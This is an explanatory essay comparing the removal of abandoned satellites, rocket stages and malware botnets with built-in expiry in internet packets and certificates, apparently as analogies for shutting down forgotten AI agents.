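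Even a government with the money to remove debris can't tow away another country's dead satellite without permission, because that would interfere with the other country's property. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registered an object keeps jurisdiction and control over it, and going into space doesn't change who owns it. The treaty makes no exception for objects that have stopped working. Space law also has no equivalent of the maritime rule that lets a ship's crew claim a reward for salvaging a wreck, and an object doesn't become ownerless because its operator has lost interest or gone bankrupt.

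Liability gives the owner another reason to insist on being asked. The 1972 Liability Convention makes the states that launched an object liable for damage it causes, even after its mission ends. If a foreign tug breaks up a rocket stage or drops it on a town, the original launching state may face a claim along with the state that sent the tug. Removal craft also raise a military concern, because they could seize working satellites as well as dead ones.

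Consent is a serious obstacle because Russia would have to agree to the removal of most of the Soviet-designed stages on Liou's list. He thought rocket stages would be easier to negotiate over than satellites, since they contain no sensitive instruments. So far, ClearSpace and Astroscale have avoided the problem by working on objects from their customers' own space programmes.

### A million satellites

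Most of this research assumed that launches would continue at roughly their past rate. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator that licenses satellites, approved Starmind, a SpaceX plan for up to a million orbital data centres. About 16,000 satellites are in orbit now, according to *SpaceX's million-satellite plan sparks fears of collisions in space* (Greenwood, 2026).

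In July, Lewis (2026) examined Starmind and 15 other large satellite constellations in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*. Hannah Richter reported on the study in *Science* on 7 August. Lewis adapted the threshold calculation to satellites that dodge collisions and that their operators replace every five years. He also assumed that each constellation was alone in its orbit, with no existing debris. Even so, six of the 16 passed the runaway threshold, and three more were unstable.

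Most of Lewis's assumptions favour the operators. He assumes that dodging prevents 99% of collisions, every warning arrives in time, and only one satellite in a hundred fails. But the count of six is less certain. With the satellite data he started from, only Starmind and the Chinese constellation Guowang were in runaway. Two others were in runaway when he assumed heavier satellites or satellites without engines, and the filings for the remaining two had too little detail for a full assessment. One of these, Cowboy Space's Stampede, would have 20,000 satellites. Its limit is about 40,000 if they resemble Amazon's and about 17,000 if they resemble Starlink's.

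The result for Starmind is more robust, because it didn't change when Lewis substituted the much larger satellite that SpaceX describes. The result for Blue Origin's Project Sunrise is also more robust. Part of the project would fly at 1,800 kilometres, where there is so little air that the calculated limit is less than one satellite.

A constellation's size alone is a poor guide to its danger. A planned Starlink phone service with 15,000 satellites stayed below both thresholds, while a Eutelsat constellation of 528 was unstable. Lewis complains that regulators generally assess the risk from a single satellite and neglect the total. His results also complicate the 1981 remedy, because a passivated satellite can no longer avoid collisions. In his model, satellites that stayed under control until re-entry did better than those that operators passivated and left to fall within the FCC's five-year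 limit.

Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, doubts that such a simple model is adequate. Swope prefers the models NASA and ESA use, which follow individual satellites (Simanaitis 2026, *Fender-Benders ’Way Up There Part 2*, quoting Richter's article). The objection is fair for borderline cases but weaker for Starmind, where Lewis found that even large changes to the inputs did not change the result.

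### How fast a cascade would run

None of these thresholds is tied to a date. Lewis uses "runaway" to mean growth without limit "over an infinite amount of time", and he and Kessler expected fragments to increase slowly in the unstable regions. In Liou and Johnson's simulation, shattering collisions happened about once every 18 years. Even the higher rate that Locke and colleagues expect among today's dead objects works out at one every six or seven years.

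One could reply that operators will have time to adapt by adding shielding, tracking smaller pieces, flying lower, or waiting for cheaper tugs. Locke and colleagues use a version of this argument to justify looking only 30 years ahead, since later technology might make today's methods obsolete. This argument is a good reason not to spend a billion dollars a year on first-generation removal craft.

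It is a weaker reason for doing nothing, because adapting costs money long before an orbit becomes unusable. Payload's *There Are Too Many Spacecraft in LEO* warns that the technology needed to avoid collisions could make some orbits too expensive for operators. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note, says debris could make the most popular orbits too expensive even without a runaway chain of collisions.

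Adaptation also has to keep working every day. The time available to avoid a collision has shrunk from months to days, according to Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions—Now They Have Days*, though the measure it relies on ignores differences in how operators manoeuvre. A software fault or a strong solar storm could leave many satellites unable to avoid collisions at the same time. A single crash would not amount to a cascade, but at 900 kilometres its fragments would stay in orbit for centuries.

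Only satellites that still have an operator can dodge. The heavy rocket stages on Liou's list can't move out of each other's way, and a collision between two of them would scatter fragments through the orbits of satellites below. His simulations assumed that removals would begin in 2020. At five a year, about 30 of those objects would be gone by now.

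## Deadlines for disposing of satellites

Disposal means taking a satellite or rocket stage out of a useful orbit when its mission ends. In low orbit, the operator usually lowers the satellite until the atmosphere can drag it down within a set number of years. A disposal deadline is the closest orbital counterpart to compulsory shutdown for AI agents, because it requires operators to act while they still have control.

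NASA proposed the first deadline, 25 years, in the 1990s. It wanted to limit debris without making satellites carry too much extra propellant, according to *Space Innovation; Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2022), the FCC order that later shortened the deadline. Other space agencies and their joint technical forum, the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, also adopted the 25-year guideline. It wasn't legally binding, but the FCC used it when deciding on licences.

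In September 2022 the FCC cut the limit from 25 years to five. Companies that opposed the change cited a NASA study, which found that it would reduce debris by only 10% over 200 years, "not a statistically significant benefit". Darren McKnight of the tracking company LeoLabs replied that the study missed most of the benefit. Debris below about 800 kilometres falls within decades, so it hardly affects a total taken after two centuries, but it endangers working satellites in the meantime. McKnight also pointed out that 25 years is five generations of satellites, and that a dead satellite makes 135,000 uncontrolled orbits in that time.

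The FCC agreed with McKnight. NASA's result may still be correct over the very long run, but the operators who have to dodge dead satellites plan over years or decades. Locke and colleagues also found high returns from earlier disposal on that timescale.

### Whom the five-year rule binds

The FCC licenses satellites because it regulates the radio links they depend on. Its disposal rule covers the commercial, experimental and amateur satellites it licenses, as well as foreign satellites whose operators want to serve American customers, but not the US government's own satellites. Under the rule, satellites that end their missions in low orbit, or pass through it, and then re-enter without control must come down as soon as practicable and within five years of the end of their missions.

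Satellites already in orbit are exempt. The FCC gave companies with existing licences two years to adapt, so the limit applies to launches after 29 September 2024. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) put the rule into effect that August.

The five-year period starts when a satellite loses the ability to avoid collisions or, if it never had that ability, when it completes its main mission. A company can therefore take a satellite out of service and leave it in orbit without starting the five-year period, as long as the satellite can still manoeuvre. This rule is reasonable for preventing collisions, but it does little to prevent neglect.

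In July 2026 the FCC replaced Part 25, the satellite rules that contained the five-year limit, with a new Part 100. The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) describes a licensing "assembly line", in which the agency presumes that an application serves the public interest if it complies with the rules. Under Part 100, a company can get a conditional licence before finishing its disposal plan. But *Ground Control to Major Reform*, by the lawyers Perry and Goel (2026), explains that the company can't launch or operate satellites until the FCC has approved the plan. At the end of July the FCC had yet to announce when Part 100 would take effect, and it was asking for comments on further debris requirements.

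Rocket stages fall under a different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches. The FAA's *Mitigation Methods for Launch Vehicle Upper Stages* (2023) proposed that companies remove upper stages from orbit within 25 years of launch. The agency withdrew the proposal in a notice of the same name (2026). SpaceX, Blue Origin and others had objected to the cost and questioned the agency's authority, according to Gizmodo's *Rocket Companies Win as Feds Retreat on Orbital Debris Crackdown*. The FAA gave similar reasons for the withdrawal and said it would study the matter further.

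Europe's closest equivalent is a standard that ESA introduced in 2023. It also sets a five-year limit, and requires the chance of hitting anything larger than a centimetre between the end of the mission and re-entry to stay below one in 1,000. The second condition matters because a large satellite in a crowded orbit can do a lot of damage in five years. But ESA is a space agency, not a regulator, so it can impose the standard only on its own projects. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed an EU Space Act, which would set debris rules for any operator serving the European market, including foreign ones.

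### The first fine

In 2002 the television company DISH launched the satellite EchoStar-7 into geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where there is no air to drag a dead satellite down. Operators dispose of satellites in this orbit by raising them into a "graveyard" orbit. In 2012 the FCC approved a plan in which DISH promised to raise EchoStar-7 by 300 kilometres at the end of its mission.

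DISH estimated from the remaining fuel that it would dispose of the satellite in May 2022. That February it found very little propellant left, and it raised the satellite only about 122 kilometres above geostationary orbit, according to the FCC (2023). International guidelines protect a zone that extends 200 kilometres above that orbit, so DISH left the satellite inside the zone it was supposed to clear.

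The five-year rule covers only low orbit, so it didn't apply. The FCC could act because the disposal plan was part of DISH's licence, and American law forbids operating a satellite radio except on the terms of a licence. US slides published by UNOOSA, the United Nations space office, cite DISH's failure to meet a licence term as the legal basis of the case. In October 2023 DISH admitted liability, agreed to a compliance plan and paid $150,000.

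DISH made a profit of about $200 million in the second quarter of that year, according to Advanced Television's *FCC fines Dish's EchoStar over satellite debris* (2023). At that rate, it earned back the fine in less than two hours. A fine of this size can't deter a company from using a satellite's last fuel to keep it in service for a few more weeks. The threat to future licences is probably a stronger deterrent, at least for a company that plans to keep launching satellites.

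### How many operators meet the deadlines

ESA estimates compliance from tracking data. It can measure how an orbit changes and predict when an object will fall, but it can't reliably tell whether an operator has emptied the tanks. Its breakdown of satellites that ended their missions in low orbit since 2020 gives these results:

| Mass of satellite | Down within 25 years | Down within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
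| Up to 10 kg | 99% | 92% |
| 10 to 100 kg | 88% | 67% |
| 100 to 1,000 kg | 92% | 88% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 57% | 40% |

The heaviest satellites, which would leave the most fragments in a collision, meet the 25-year limit least often. Lighter satellites meet it more often, but mostly without being moved. About 91% of those between 100 and 1,000 kilograms flew low enough to comply without any action by their operators. Of the few that needed to move, only about one in ten succeeded.

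When ESA leaves out satellites that complied without any action, the share that operators successfully disposed of over the past decade ranges from 5% to 85%, depending on the year, and is rising. Under the five-year limit, it ranges from 5% to 65%. But a satellite counts as a success even if its operator lowered it from an orbit that already met the limit, as operators of large constellations often do. Such manoeuvres shorten the satellite's time in orbit, but they don't show that operators can reliably bring satellites down from high orbits.

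Rocket stages do better on the same measure: between 45% and 90% succeeded under the 25-year limit, and between 30% and 80% under the five-year limit. The share of stages that made a controlled re-entry rose from 10% to over 65% in a decade. A stage usually finishes its job within hours of launch, when its engine and batteries still work, whereas a satellite has to dispose of itself after years of wear.

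Choosing a low orbit is the more dependable way to meet a deadline, because it works even if the satellite fails on its first day. However, McKnight and the Japanese company Astroscale told the FCC that the 25-year guideline had made orbits below about 650 kilometres more crowded by drawing in satellites that could comply there without doing anything.

### A satellite that has failed can't obey

No deadline can bring down a satellite whose radio or engine has broken. Suppose that 1,000 satellites a year end their missions at an altitude where a dead one stays up for 200 years. Some fail and remain there, and operators bring the others down exactly at the deadline. The number of dead satellites in orbit eventually settles at these levels:

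| Successful disposals | 25-year deadline | 5-year deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 42,500 | 24,500 |
| 95% | 33,750 | 14,750 |
| 99% | 26,750 | 6,950 |

The example leaves out collisions. In the top row, shortening the deadline from 25 years to five removes 18,000 satellites. Bringing every working satellite down immediately would then remove only another 4,500, because the other 20,000 have failed. Raising the success rate from 90% to 99% instead would remove 17,550. The five-year rule therefore makes reliability more important. ESA calls 90% a common target and says the rate needs to approach 100%. ESA's slides *SDM compliance evolution* give a provisional aim of 93 to 95% for future requirements.

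Some companies asked the FCC to exempt failed satellites from the five-year limit. Amazon's Kuiper, for instance, wanted the limit to apply only to normal operations. The FCC refused a blanket exception. It said that reliability estimates belong in the licence application, when engineers can still change the design, and that a satellite in operation either meets the limit or misses it. An operator can ask for a waiver, and the FCC will consider what caused the failure and what the operator did to prevent it, but it warned that it would not grant waivers liberally.

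This is a sensible way to divide the burden. The prospect of punishment can make companies test their hardware more thoroughly and keep more fuel in reserve, although punishing the owner of a dead satellite doesn't move it. Starting disposal before the satellite wears out also helps, though it means losing some service. EchoStar-7 still responded to commands when DISH discovered the fuel shortage, and a larger reserve or an earlier retirement might have left enough fuel to dispose of it properly.

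### Retired satellites that still take commands

A satellite that still works but no longer has a mission poses a different risk, because somebody else might take control of it. In *The Vulnerabilities Less Exploited*, a paper for a 2023 workshop on space security, Lee and Falco argue that such satellites are easier targets than those still in service. Attackers could disable one and leave it blocking a valuable orbit, or use its engine to steer it into another object.

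Most of the weaknesses they describe come from a loss of attention. In a textbook example of a small satellite mission, the staff falls from 14 full-time positions during the first checks after launch to 4.5 in normal operation and 1.7 late in the mission. The remaining staff may dismiss a strange log entry because they don't expect anyone to attack an old satellite. Operators may stop updating its software, and former staff who have moved to other projects may still have working access. A retired satellite may also keep its radio links to the rest of its constellation, so an intruder could use it to send malicious commands to satellites still in service.

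This period can be long. Iridium, which runs a satellite phone network, replaced its first constellation of 66 satellites and then took two to three years to finish disposing of the old ones, partly because it had to get its plan approved. That is well within the 25-year guideline. Under the FCC's newer definition, the five-year clock wouldn't start until such satellites could no longer maneuver to avoid collisions.

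The danger remains hypothetical, since Lee and Falco know of no public incident. Their count of 2,000 to 3,000 inactive satellites in low orbit is rough, and it includes many old ones that nobody could steer because their tanks are empty. Still, the argument doesn't depend on the count, because one retired satellite with fuel and a link to its constellation would be enough to pose the danger.

The main proposed remedy is faster disposal. Another is to replace a retired satellite's software with a version that can only carry out disposal, as Iridium partly did. A third is a "cyber-safe mode" in which the satellite disposes of itself and rejects other commands unless the operator passes a strict identity check. But the radio link an intruder could use is also the one the operator needs to avoid a collision or correct a failed descent, so locking a satellite too early could make it impossible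 to rescue. Passivation removes the energy an intruder could use, but it also leaves the satellite unable to avoid collisions. The safest order is therefore to remove old access rights as soon as service ends, bring the satellite down quickly, and give up control only when the descent no longer needs it.

### Deposits and yearly fees

A deadline gives operators no reason to dispose of satellites sooner than required, and it doesn't limit how many they launch. Economists have suggested charging operators for the risk instead.

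In *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry* (2020), Akhil Rao, Matthew Burgess and Daniel Kaffine proposed a yearly fee for every satellite in orbit. Companies launch too many satellites because they bear only a small part of the collision risk they create. In the paper's model of commercial launches and debris in low orbit, the best fee rises by 14% a year and reaches about $235,000 per satellite in 2040. With the fee, the long-run value of the industry in 2040 is about $3 trillion, compared with $600 billion without it. Rao and his colleagues also found that removing debris can make congestion more costly, because cleaner orbits encourage more launches.

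If the fee rises 14% a year to reach $235,000, it would be about $37,500 in 2026. If the fee also applied to dead satellites and stayed at the 2026 level, a satellite that took 25 years to fall would cost its owner about $940,000, and one that took five years would cost about $190,000. Operators would then save money for each year sooner they brought a satellite down, even before the legal deadline.

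The main objection is that the fee has to be international, as Rao and colleagues themselves assume, because companies could avoid one country's fee by registering their satellites elsewhere. The five-year rule suggests a partial answer, since a country with a large market can impose conditions on foreign operators who want to sell there. Setting the amount is also difficult. The risk from a satellite depends on its altitude and size, and the debris models needed to price that risk give widely different results, as Locke and colleagues found. Nor would the fee work on a company that has gone bankrupt, since it would stop paying while its satellites stayed in orbit.

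A deposit solves the problem of bankruptcy because the operator pays before launch and gets the money back after disposal. Suppose the deposit is $1 million per satellite. An operator whose disposals fail 5% of the time would expect to lose $50,000 per satellite, and one whose disposals fail 1% of the time would expect to lose $10,000. The first operator could therefore justify spending up to $40,000 per satellite to cut its failure rate to 1%, and it could decide this without a regulator inspecting the design.

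The drawback is that deposits for 10,000 satellites would tie up $10 billion for as long as the satellites stay up. Operators could instead buy a bond from a financial company that promises to pay if disposal fails, and that company would presumably charge more for unreliable satellites. But a start-up might find even the bond too expensive. If the deposit is too small, an operator may prefer to forfeit it and use the disposal fuel to earn money for another year.

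In 2020 the FCC asked for comments on bonds that would depend on successful disposal. The bond in its 2026 rules instead discourages companies from claiming radio frequencies they don't intend to use. Companies that want protection when sharing frequencies must post $10 million, and the amount shrinks as they launch their satellites, reaching zero when 90% of the system is in orbit. By the time the first satellites are due for disposal, the operator may have no money at stake.

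## Removing malware abandoned by its operators

Removing one large object from orbit would take a tug, tens of millions of dollars and the consent of the state that registered it. Software should be easier to remove, because a single command can reach thousands of copies. PlugX, malware that gives an intruder remote control of a Windows computer, is a good test of this. One version kept spreading for years, apparently after its operators had abandoned it.

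Hacking groups linked to China have used the PlugX malware since at least 2008. In 2020 Mustang Panda, a group that the FBI says the Chinese government pays, released a version that was also a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. An infected computer copies the worm onto any USB stick that someone plugs in, and the stick infects the next computer on which someone opens it. SecurityWeek reports that the group probably wanted files from networks with no internet connection, which the worm could reach by USB stick.

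Infected computers with an internet connection keep contacting a control server for commands. This version of the worm contains a single IP address for that server. Its operators probably gave the server up because the worm had spread to more machines than they could manage.

### An address for $7

Félix Aimé and Charles Meslay, researchers at the French security firm Sekoia, noticed that nothing was answering at the address that machines infected with the PlugX malware were contacting. They acquired the address for $7 in September 2023, according to the slides of their conference talk, *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024). They then set up a sinkhole there, a server that receives the messages infected machines send to the attackers. Sekoia had expected a few thousand victims, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*, but the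 server received about 1,000 requests a second.

Over six months, more than 2.5 million IP addresses in over 170 countries contacted the sinkhole, and 90,000 to 100,000 did so on a typical day. About 15 countries accounted for over 80% of the infections, and Nigeria, India, Iran, Indonesia and the United States had the most.

These are counts of addresses, and the number of computers could be quite different. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), a study of an older worm, notes that German internet providers typically gave a customer a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer could keep one for months. One infected German laptop could therefore appear as 180 addresses in half a year. Address counts can also be too low, because many computers can share one address, which the study found to be common among Indian providers.

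The steady daily count of 100,000 is a safer guide to the network's size than the several million victims Sekoia has spoken of. In their slides, Aimé and Meslay call the network "essentially a small botnet", a botnet being a group of infected machines under common control. SecurityWeek also reports 20,000 new infections a day. In the stock and inflow model, the two daily figures would mean that an infection lasts five days on average, which seems too short because PlugX restarts whenever the computer does. Most of the 20,000 were probably old infections with new addresses.

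An abandoned botnet is still dangerous because anyone who acquires its control address can send orders to all the infected computers. Two researchers took control of this one for a few dollars, and they say the same method has worked in other cases. Retired satellites that still accept commands pose the same kind of risk, though for satellites it remains hypothetical.

### What the delete command could reach

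PlugX has a built-in command that makes it delete itself. Aimé and Meslay found that the sinkhole could trigger this command on every infected computer with the same short reply. Because the infected computers kept contacting the sinkhole, the remover didn't have to find them.

That made removal very cheap per copy. Sekoia built a web portal for the clean-up in a week. Suppose that week cost $10,000, an invented figure, and that each of the roughly 95,000 addresses seen in a day was one computer. Cleaning them all would then have cost about 11 cents per computer, not counting the time of police and lawyers. By comparison, the estimates for towing down an empty Delta stage started at $3 million.

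The delete command leaves the USB stick infected, however, and the stick can reinfect the computer the next time someone opens it. Aimé and Meslay therefore wrote a small program that could also clean a stick that was plugged in at the time and restore its owner's files. They considered this method very intrusive because it moves and deletes files on a stranger's stick. The campaign mostly used the delete command.

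Neither method reaches computers that never go online, which the worm was designed to get into. Neither can clean a USB stick that isn't plugged in. Aimé and Meslay concluded that the way the worm spreads makes it "nearly unstoppable". Cleaning the online computers reduces the number of infected machines, but infected sticks can still cause new infections.

### Permission to clean a stranger's computer

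Sekoia could have cleaned every computer that connected to its server, but it had no right to change any of them. Few owners knew their computers were infected, and Sekoia could see only their IP addresses, so it couldn't ask them for permission. A private company that sent commands to computers in 170 countries might have broken the law in many of those countries, even if every command was helpful.

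Aimé and Meslay proposed "sovereign disinfection", in which each country decides whether to have its networks cleaned. A national authority gave Sekoia a list of the networks it was willing to have cleaned. The list was necessary because a computer in one country can connect to the internet through another, for example by satellite. The authority then got access to the clean-up system for three months.

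The Paris prosecutor's office opened the clean-up as a judicial operation on 18 July 2024, after a report from Sekoia, and the Gendarmerie's national cyber unit helped supervise it. Sekoia's method reached partner countries through Europol, the European Union's police agency. The Hacker News reported in *PlugX Malware* (2024) that about a hundred victims in France, Malta, Portugal, Croatia, Slovakia and Austria had benefited by the end of July.

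The United States used search warrants to remove the worm. An American judge can normally authorise searches only within the judge's own district, but in hacking cases where the damaged computers are spread over five or more districts, a federal rule lets one judge approve a remote search of all of them. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* (December 2024) treats the worm as evidence and an instrument of a crime, which agents may seize, and they seize it by deleting it. The FBI had tested the deletion command and found that it harmed no legitimate files. The warrant didn't allow agents to read or copy anything belonging to the computers' owners.

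Nobody asked the owners beforehand in this case either, and the FBI notified them afterwards through their internet providers. It had asked the court to keep the operation secret until 11 January 2025 because publicity might prompt the hackers to change the worm. That reason is weak because Sekoia had presented its findings in public in April 2024 and the French had announced their clean-up in July, before the first American warrant. The FBI may have been more worried than Sekoia because it believed Mustang Panda was still using this version of PlugX, whereas Sekoia thought the group had abandoned it.

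Removing malware, like removing a satellite, required a state's agreement. But a state has to agree to the removal of each satellite individually, while a prosecutor or judge could give permission for thousands of computers at once. The American warrant also depends on a crime. An AI agent that somebody lawfully started and then forgot about isn't evidence of hacking, so this kind of warrant wouldn't cover it.

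### How much the campaign cleaned

Of the countries Sekoia alerted, 34 asked for data on infected networks and 22 were interested in cleaning them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. Ten went ahead with the cleaning. The sinkhole sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 IP addresses, or about 11 per address. Either many of these addresses were each shared by several computers, or USB sticks kept reinfecting the same machines.

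The 5,539 addresses equal about 6% of the number that contacted the sinkhole on a single day, and 0.2% of the 2.5 million it recorded in six months. In an updated report from December 2024, quoted by The Hacker News, Sekoia wrote that the small number was unsurprising because the countries that asked for the clean-up weren't the most infected ones, and some approved only specific networks or addresses. The campaign stayed small because most governments never agreed to it, not because of price or technology.

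The American operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* (US Department of Justice, January 2025). At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the control server since September 2023, so the number of computers and networks cleaned was about 9% of the number of addresses. The share of infected computers cleaned was probably higher, since some had used several addresses and others had been scrapped or repaired before the first warrant.

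The FBI needed nine warrants, each lasting 14 days, between 28 August 2024 and 3 January 2025. In mid-December it told the court that it was still finding infected computers at a consistent rate and that numerous American machines remained infected. The rate should have fallen if the operation had been running out of infected computers. Some machines may rarely have been online, and USB sticks may have infected new ones. When the last warrant expired and the operation ended, infected computers were still contacting the malware's control server.

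### Emotet's uninstaller and Conficker's long survival

Software can be removed with little effort through an update channel as well as through a built-in delete command. Emotet was a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to the computers in it. Infected machines contacted its servers about every 15 minutes. In January 2021 police gained access to some of these servers and replaced the malware's next update with a file of their own, as the FBI agent Blair Newman (2021) describes in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*. The file cut each computer off from the criminals and connected it to police servers. Police could then collect evidence and identify victims to notify until 25 April, when the file uninstalled Emotet.

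The number of computers this cleaned is uncertain. Newman's affidavit gives 1.6 million infected computers worldwide over the ten months before the operation. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* says that roughly one million were getting rid of the malware, but gives the same figure for the whole botnet. TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that German police counted just over 50,000 systems redirected to their servers. The German figure is the most credible for machines the police reached, because they ran the servers. In the United States, the file reached about 2,000 of more than 45,000 computers in its first three and a half weeks. A computer had to be switched on and contact the server to receive it. The file also did not remove ransomware or other malware that Emotet had already installed.

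Conficker, the worm that Asghari and colleagues studied, had no channel that its opponents could use. It appeared in November 2008 and spread through Windows computers that lacked a recent security update. Each infected machine tried 250 new web domains every day, and the attackers needed to register only one of them to regain control. A coalition of companies and researchers had to block or register all 250 each day. In March 2009 the coalition failed to do so twice, and the attackers reached part of the botnet and installed a new version that chose from 50,000 domains a day.

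The coalition still cut off most of the botnet, and the attackers later abandoned it. The coalition owned the domains, so it could count the infected machines. It could not command them, because Conficker accepted new instructions only if they carried its authors' digital signature, which nobody could forge. Somebody had to clean each machine separately, and Conficker had switched off Windows updates and common antivirus programs, which would otherwise have done much of the cleaning.

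Nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. In the median country the number fell by 37% a year, and at that rate it takes about ten years to reach 1% of the peak. Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres that traced infected customers through their internet providers and helped them clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect from these centres, as infections fell no faster in those countries than elsewhere. Clean-up seemed even slower than the replacement of old Windows XP machines.

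Some providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer had anyone in charge. That was a mistake, since a machine with an old infection is often open to new ones. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet of the time, also appeared in the Conficker data. (Changing addresses may inflate this figure, but a day-by-day comparison still gives 6%.)

### When a kill switch doesn't last

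Mozi is a botnet of home routers, video recorders and similar devices. It has no central server, so infected devices pass instructions and copies of the malware directly to one another. In late 2023 somebody, perhaps its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out a stop command in the form of an update that removed the malware. Many people thought this was the end of Mozi.

In 2025, *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day. Earlier studies had found about 17,000 in 2022 and 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019, so the botnet was close to its old size by this measure. No one seems to be maintaining it, as the researchers saw no new versions of the malware and no new instructions during their measurements.

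Half of individual infections are gone within about ten hours, and the average infection lasts two days. Keeping Mozi at this size therefore takes thousands of new infections every day, which it gets because many devices are still unprotected. Like the one-time collection in the stock and inflow model, the kill switch didn't reduce the inflow. Only securing the devices, or keeping insecure ones off the market, would do that.

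Mohammed and colleagues suggest targeting the few devices that keep the network connected. Only 83 devices stayed active throughout the measurements, and 71% of the others had at least one of them in their contact lists. Removing these devices could disrupt communication within the botnet, but it may not stop the malware from spreading, because every infected device carries its own copy and searches for victims itself.

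### Who can give the stop command

PlugX was cheap to remove because its authors had been careless about who could command it. For $7, Sekoia gained the control it needed to delete the worm, but a criminal could have bought control of the same computers for the same price. Conficker's authors were more careful and required their digital signature on commands. This kept out both rivals and rescuers, even after the authors had no further use for the botnet.

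An AI agent's stop command should work only for authorised senders, or strangers could shut the agent down. But if only the operator is authorised, the command is useless once the operator has disappeared. Somebody likely to outlast the operator, such as the company that hosts the agent, also needs a key. A stolen key would endanger every agent it fits, but the danger would be much smaller than that of the PlugX address if the key could only stop agents and not give them new orders. The operator can also agree to such a shutdown as a condition of starting the agent, so that nobody has to ask a court for permission later.

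## Expiry built into networks: data packets and website certificates

A stop command works only if somebody notices the abandoned program and has the right to send the command. Expiry needs neither, because the limit is set from the start. Engineers have used expiry on the internet to control lost data packets and website certificates that are no longer accurate.

### Packets with a limited number of hops

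The internet carries data in small packets, which routers pass from one network to the next. Each router looks up the destination in its own table and forwards the packet to a neighbour, without planning the whole route. If two neighbours' tables disagree, for example because a cable has just failed, a packet can travel back and forth between them indefinitely.

To prevent this, every packet has a "time to live" field. *Internet Protocol* (Postel, 1981) specifies that the sender sets this field to at most 255, every router subtracts at least one, and a router destroys the packet when the number reaches zero. An earlier draft, *Internet Protocol* (RFC Editor, 1979), already included the rule, so the designers added it while the internet was still a small research network.

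The time-to-live field in a data packet was supposed to count seconds, but router makers found that hard to implement. In *Requirements for IP Version 4 Routers*, Baker (1995) reluctantly made the timing optional but kept the count of hops, meaning the routers a packet passes through. Baker considered the hop count critical because without it, looping packets could "melt down the network".

Suppose router A sends all packets for one destination to router B, and B sends them back to A. A packet reaches A with 64 hops left. A lowers the count to 63 and sends the packet to B, B lowers it to 62 and returns the packet, and so on. After 63 trips, B lowers the count to zero and discards the packet. If each trip takes a millisecond, the packet lasts 63 milliseconds. If 1,000 packets arrive every second, the number in the loop settles at 63, which is the arrival rate times the lifetime.

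Without the limit, a packet would circulate until the fault ended. After a minute, 60,000 packets would be crossing the link a total of 60 million times a second, compared with 63,000 with the limit. In practice the link would fill up well before that, and the routers would start dropping other people's packets too.

Expiry limits the damage until somebody corrects the routers' tables, although the packet never arrives. It also makes the fault easier to fix, because Baker normally requires the router to notify the sender when it discards a packet.

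Ethernet, the technology that connects computers within a building, has no such limit. Perlman and Eastlake explain that its designers included no hop count because they didn't intend anyone to forward its packets between networks. Ethernet networks therefore have to avoid even temporary loops (Touch and Perlman, 2009, *Transparent Interconnection of Lots of Links (TRILL)*).

### Why revoking certificates worked badly

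A website's certificate links its domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the domain and signs the certificate. Browsers use the certificate to confirm that they have reached the real site. It can become unreliable long before it expires, because a thief may copy the key, the domain may change owners, or the issuer may discover a mistake. Anyone who has the old key and can redirect a visitor's traffic can then impersonate the site.

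One remedy is to revoke the certificate, which means withdrawing it early. The issuer publishes a list of revoked certificates or runs a service that browsers can use to check a particular one. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), a decision by the CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers agree on rules, gives several reasons why revocation hasn't protected users well.

A browser that asks an outside company whether a certificate has been revoked reveals which site somebody is visiting. The check can also delay the page, because the page may load content from dozens of domains and the browser may have to wait for an answer about each of them. If the answers are slow, the browser may give up on the check. An attacker who can redirect a visitor's traffic can probably block the query too, so a browser that loads the page without an answer has no protection against that attack.

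The rules require issuers to revoke some certificates within 24 hours, but according to the ballot, they don't consistently do so, even when they know exactly which certificates are affected.

Browser makers have improved revocation by building their own systems for distributing revocation lists, as Dimitris Zacharopoulos of the Greek issuer HARICA pointed out in *Discussion Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025), the email thread in which Forum members debated the ballot. These systems protect users within hours of a revocation, but somebody must first notice the problem and the issuer must revoke the certificate. Expiry only requires the browser to compare a date with its clock, which the ballot calls "incredibly reliable".

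### From 398 days to 47

The Forum's first rules let a certificate last 60 months, and by 2025 the limit had fallen to 398 days. In April of that year, the Forum voted to cut it to 47 days in three steps. Twenty-five issuers and four browser makers (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) voted in favour, five issuers abstained, and nobody voted against.

If something goes wrong at a random moment, a certificate remains valid for half its lifetime on average. Shorter lifetimes reduce this period but require more renewals:

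| Certificates issued | Longest lifetime | Average time left when something goes wrong | Renewals a year, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days | 0.9 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days | 1.8 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days | 3.7 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 24 days | 7.8 |
| Optional six-day certificates | 160 hours | 3.3 days | 55 |

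The 200-day limit is now in force. In July 2026, the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026) removed some outdated references to 398 days but left the rest of the schedule unchanged. DigiCert, a large issuer, will cut its own maximum from 199 to 99 days on 1 March 2027.

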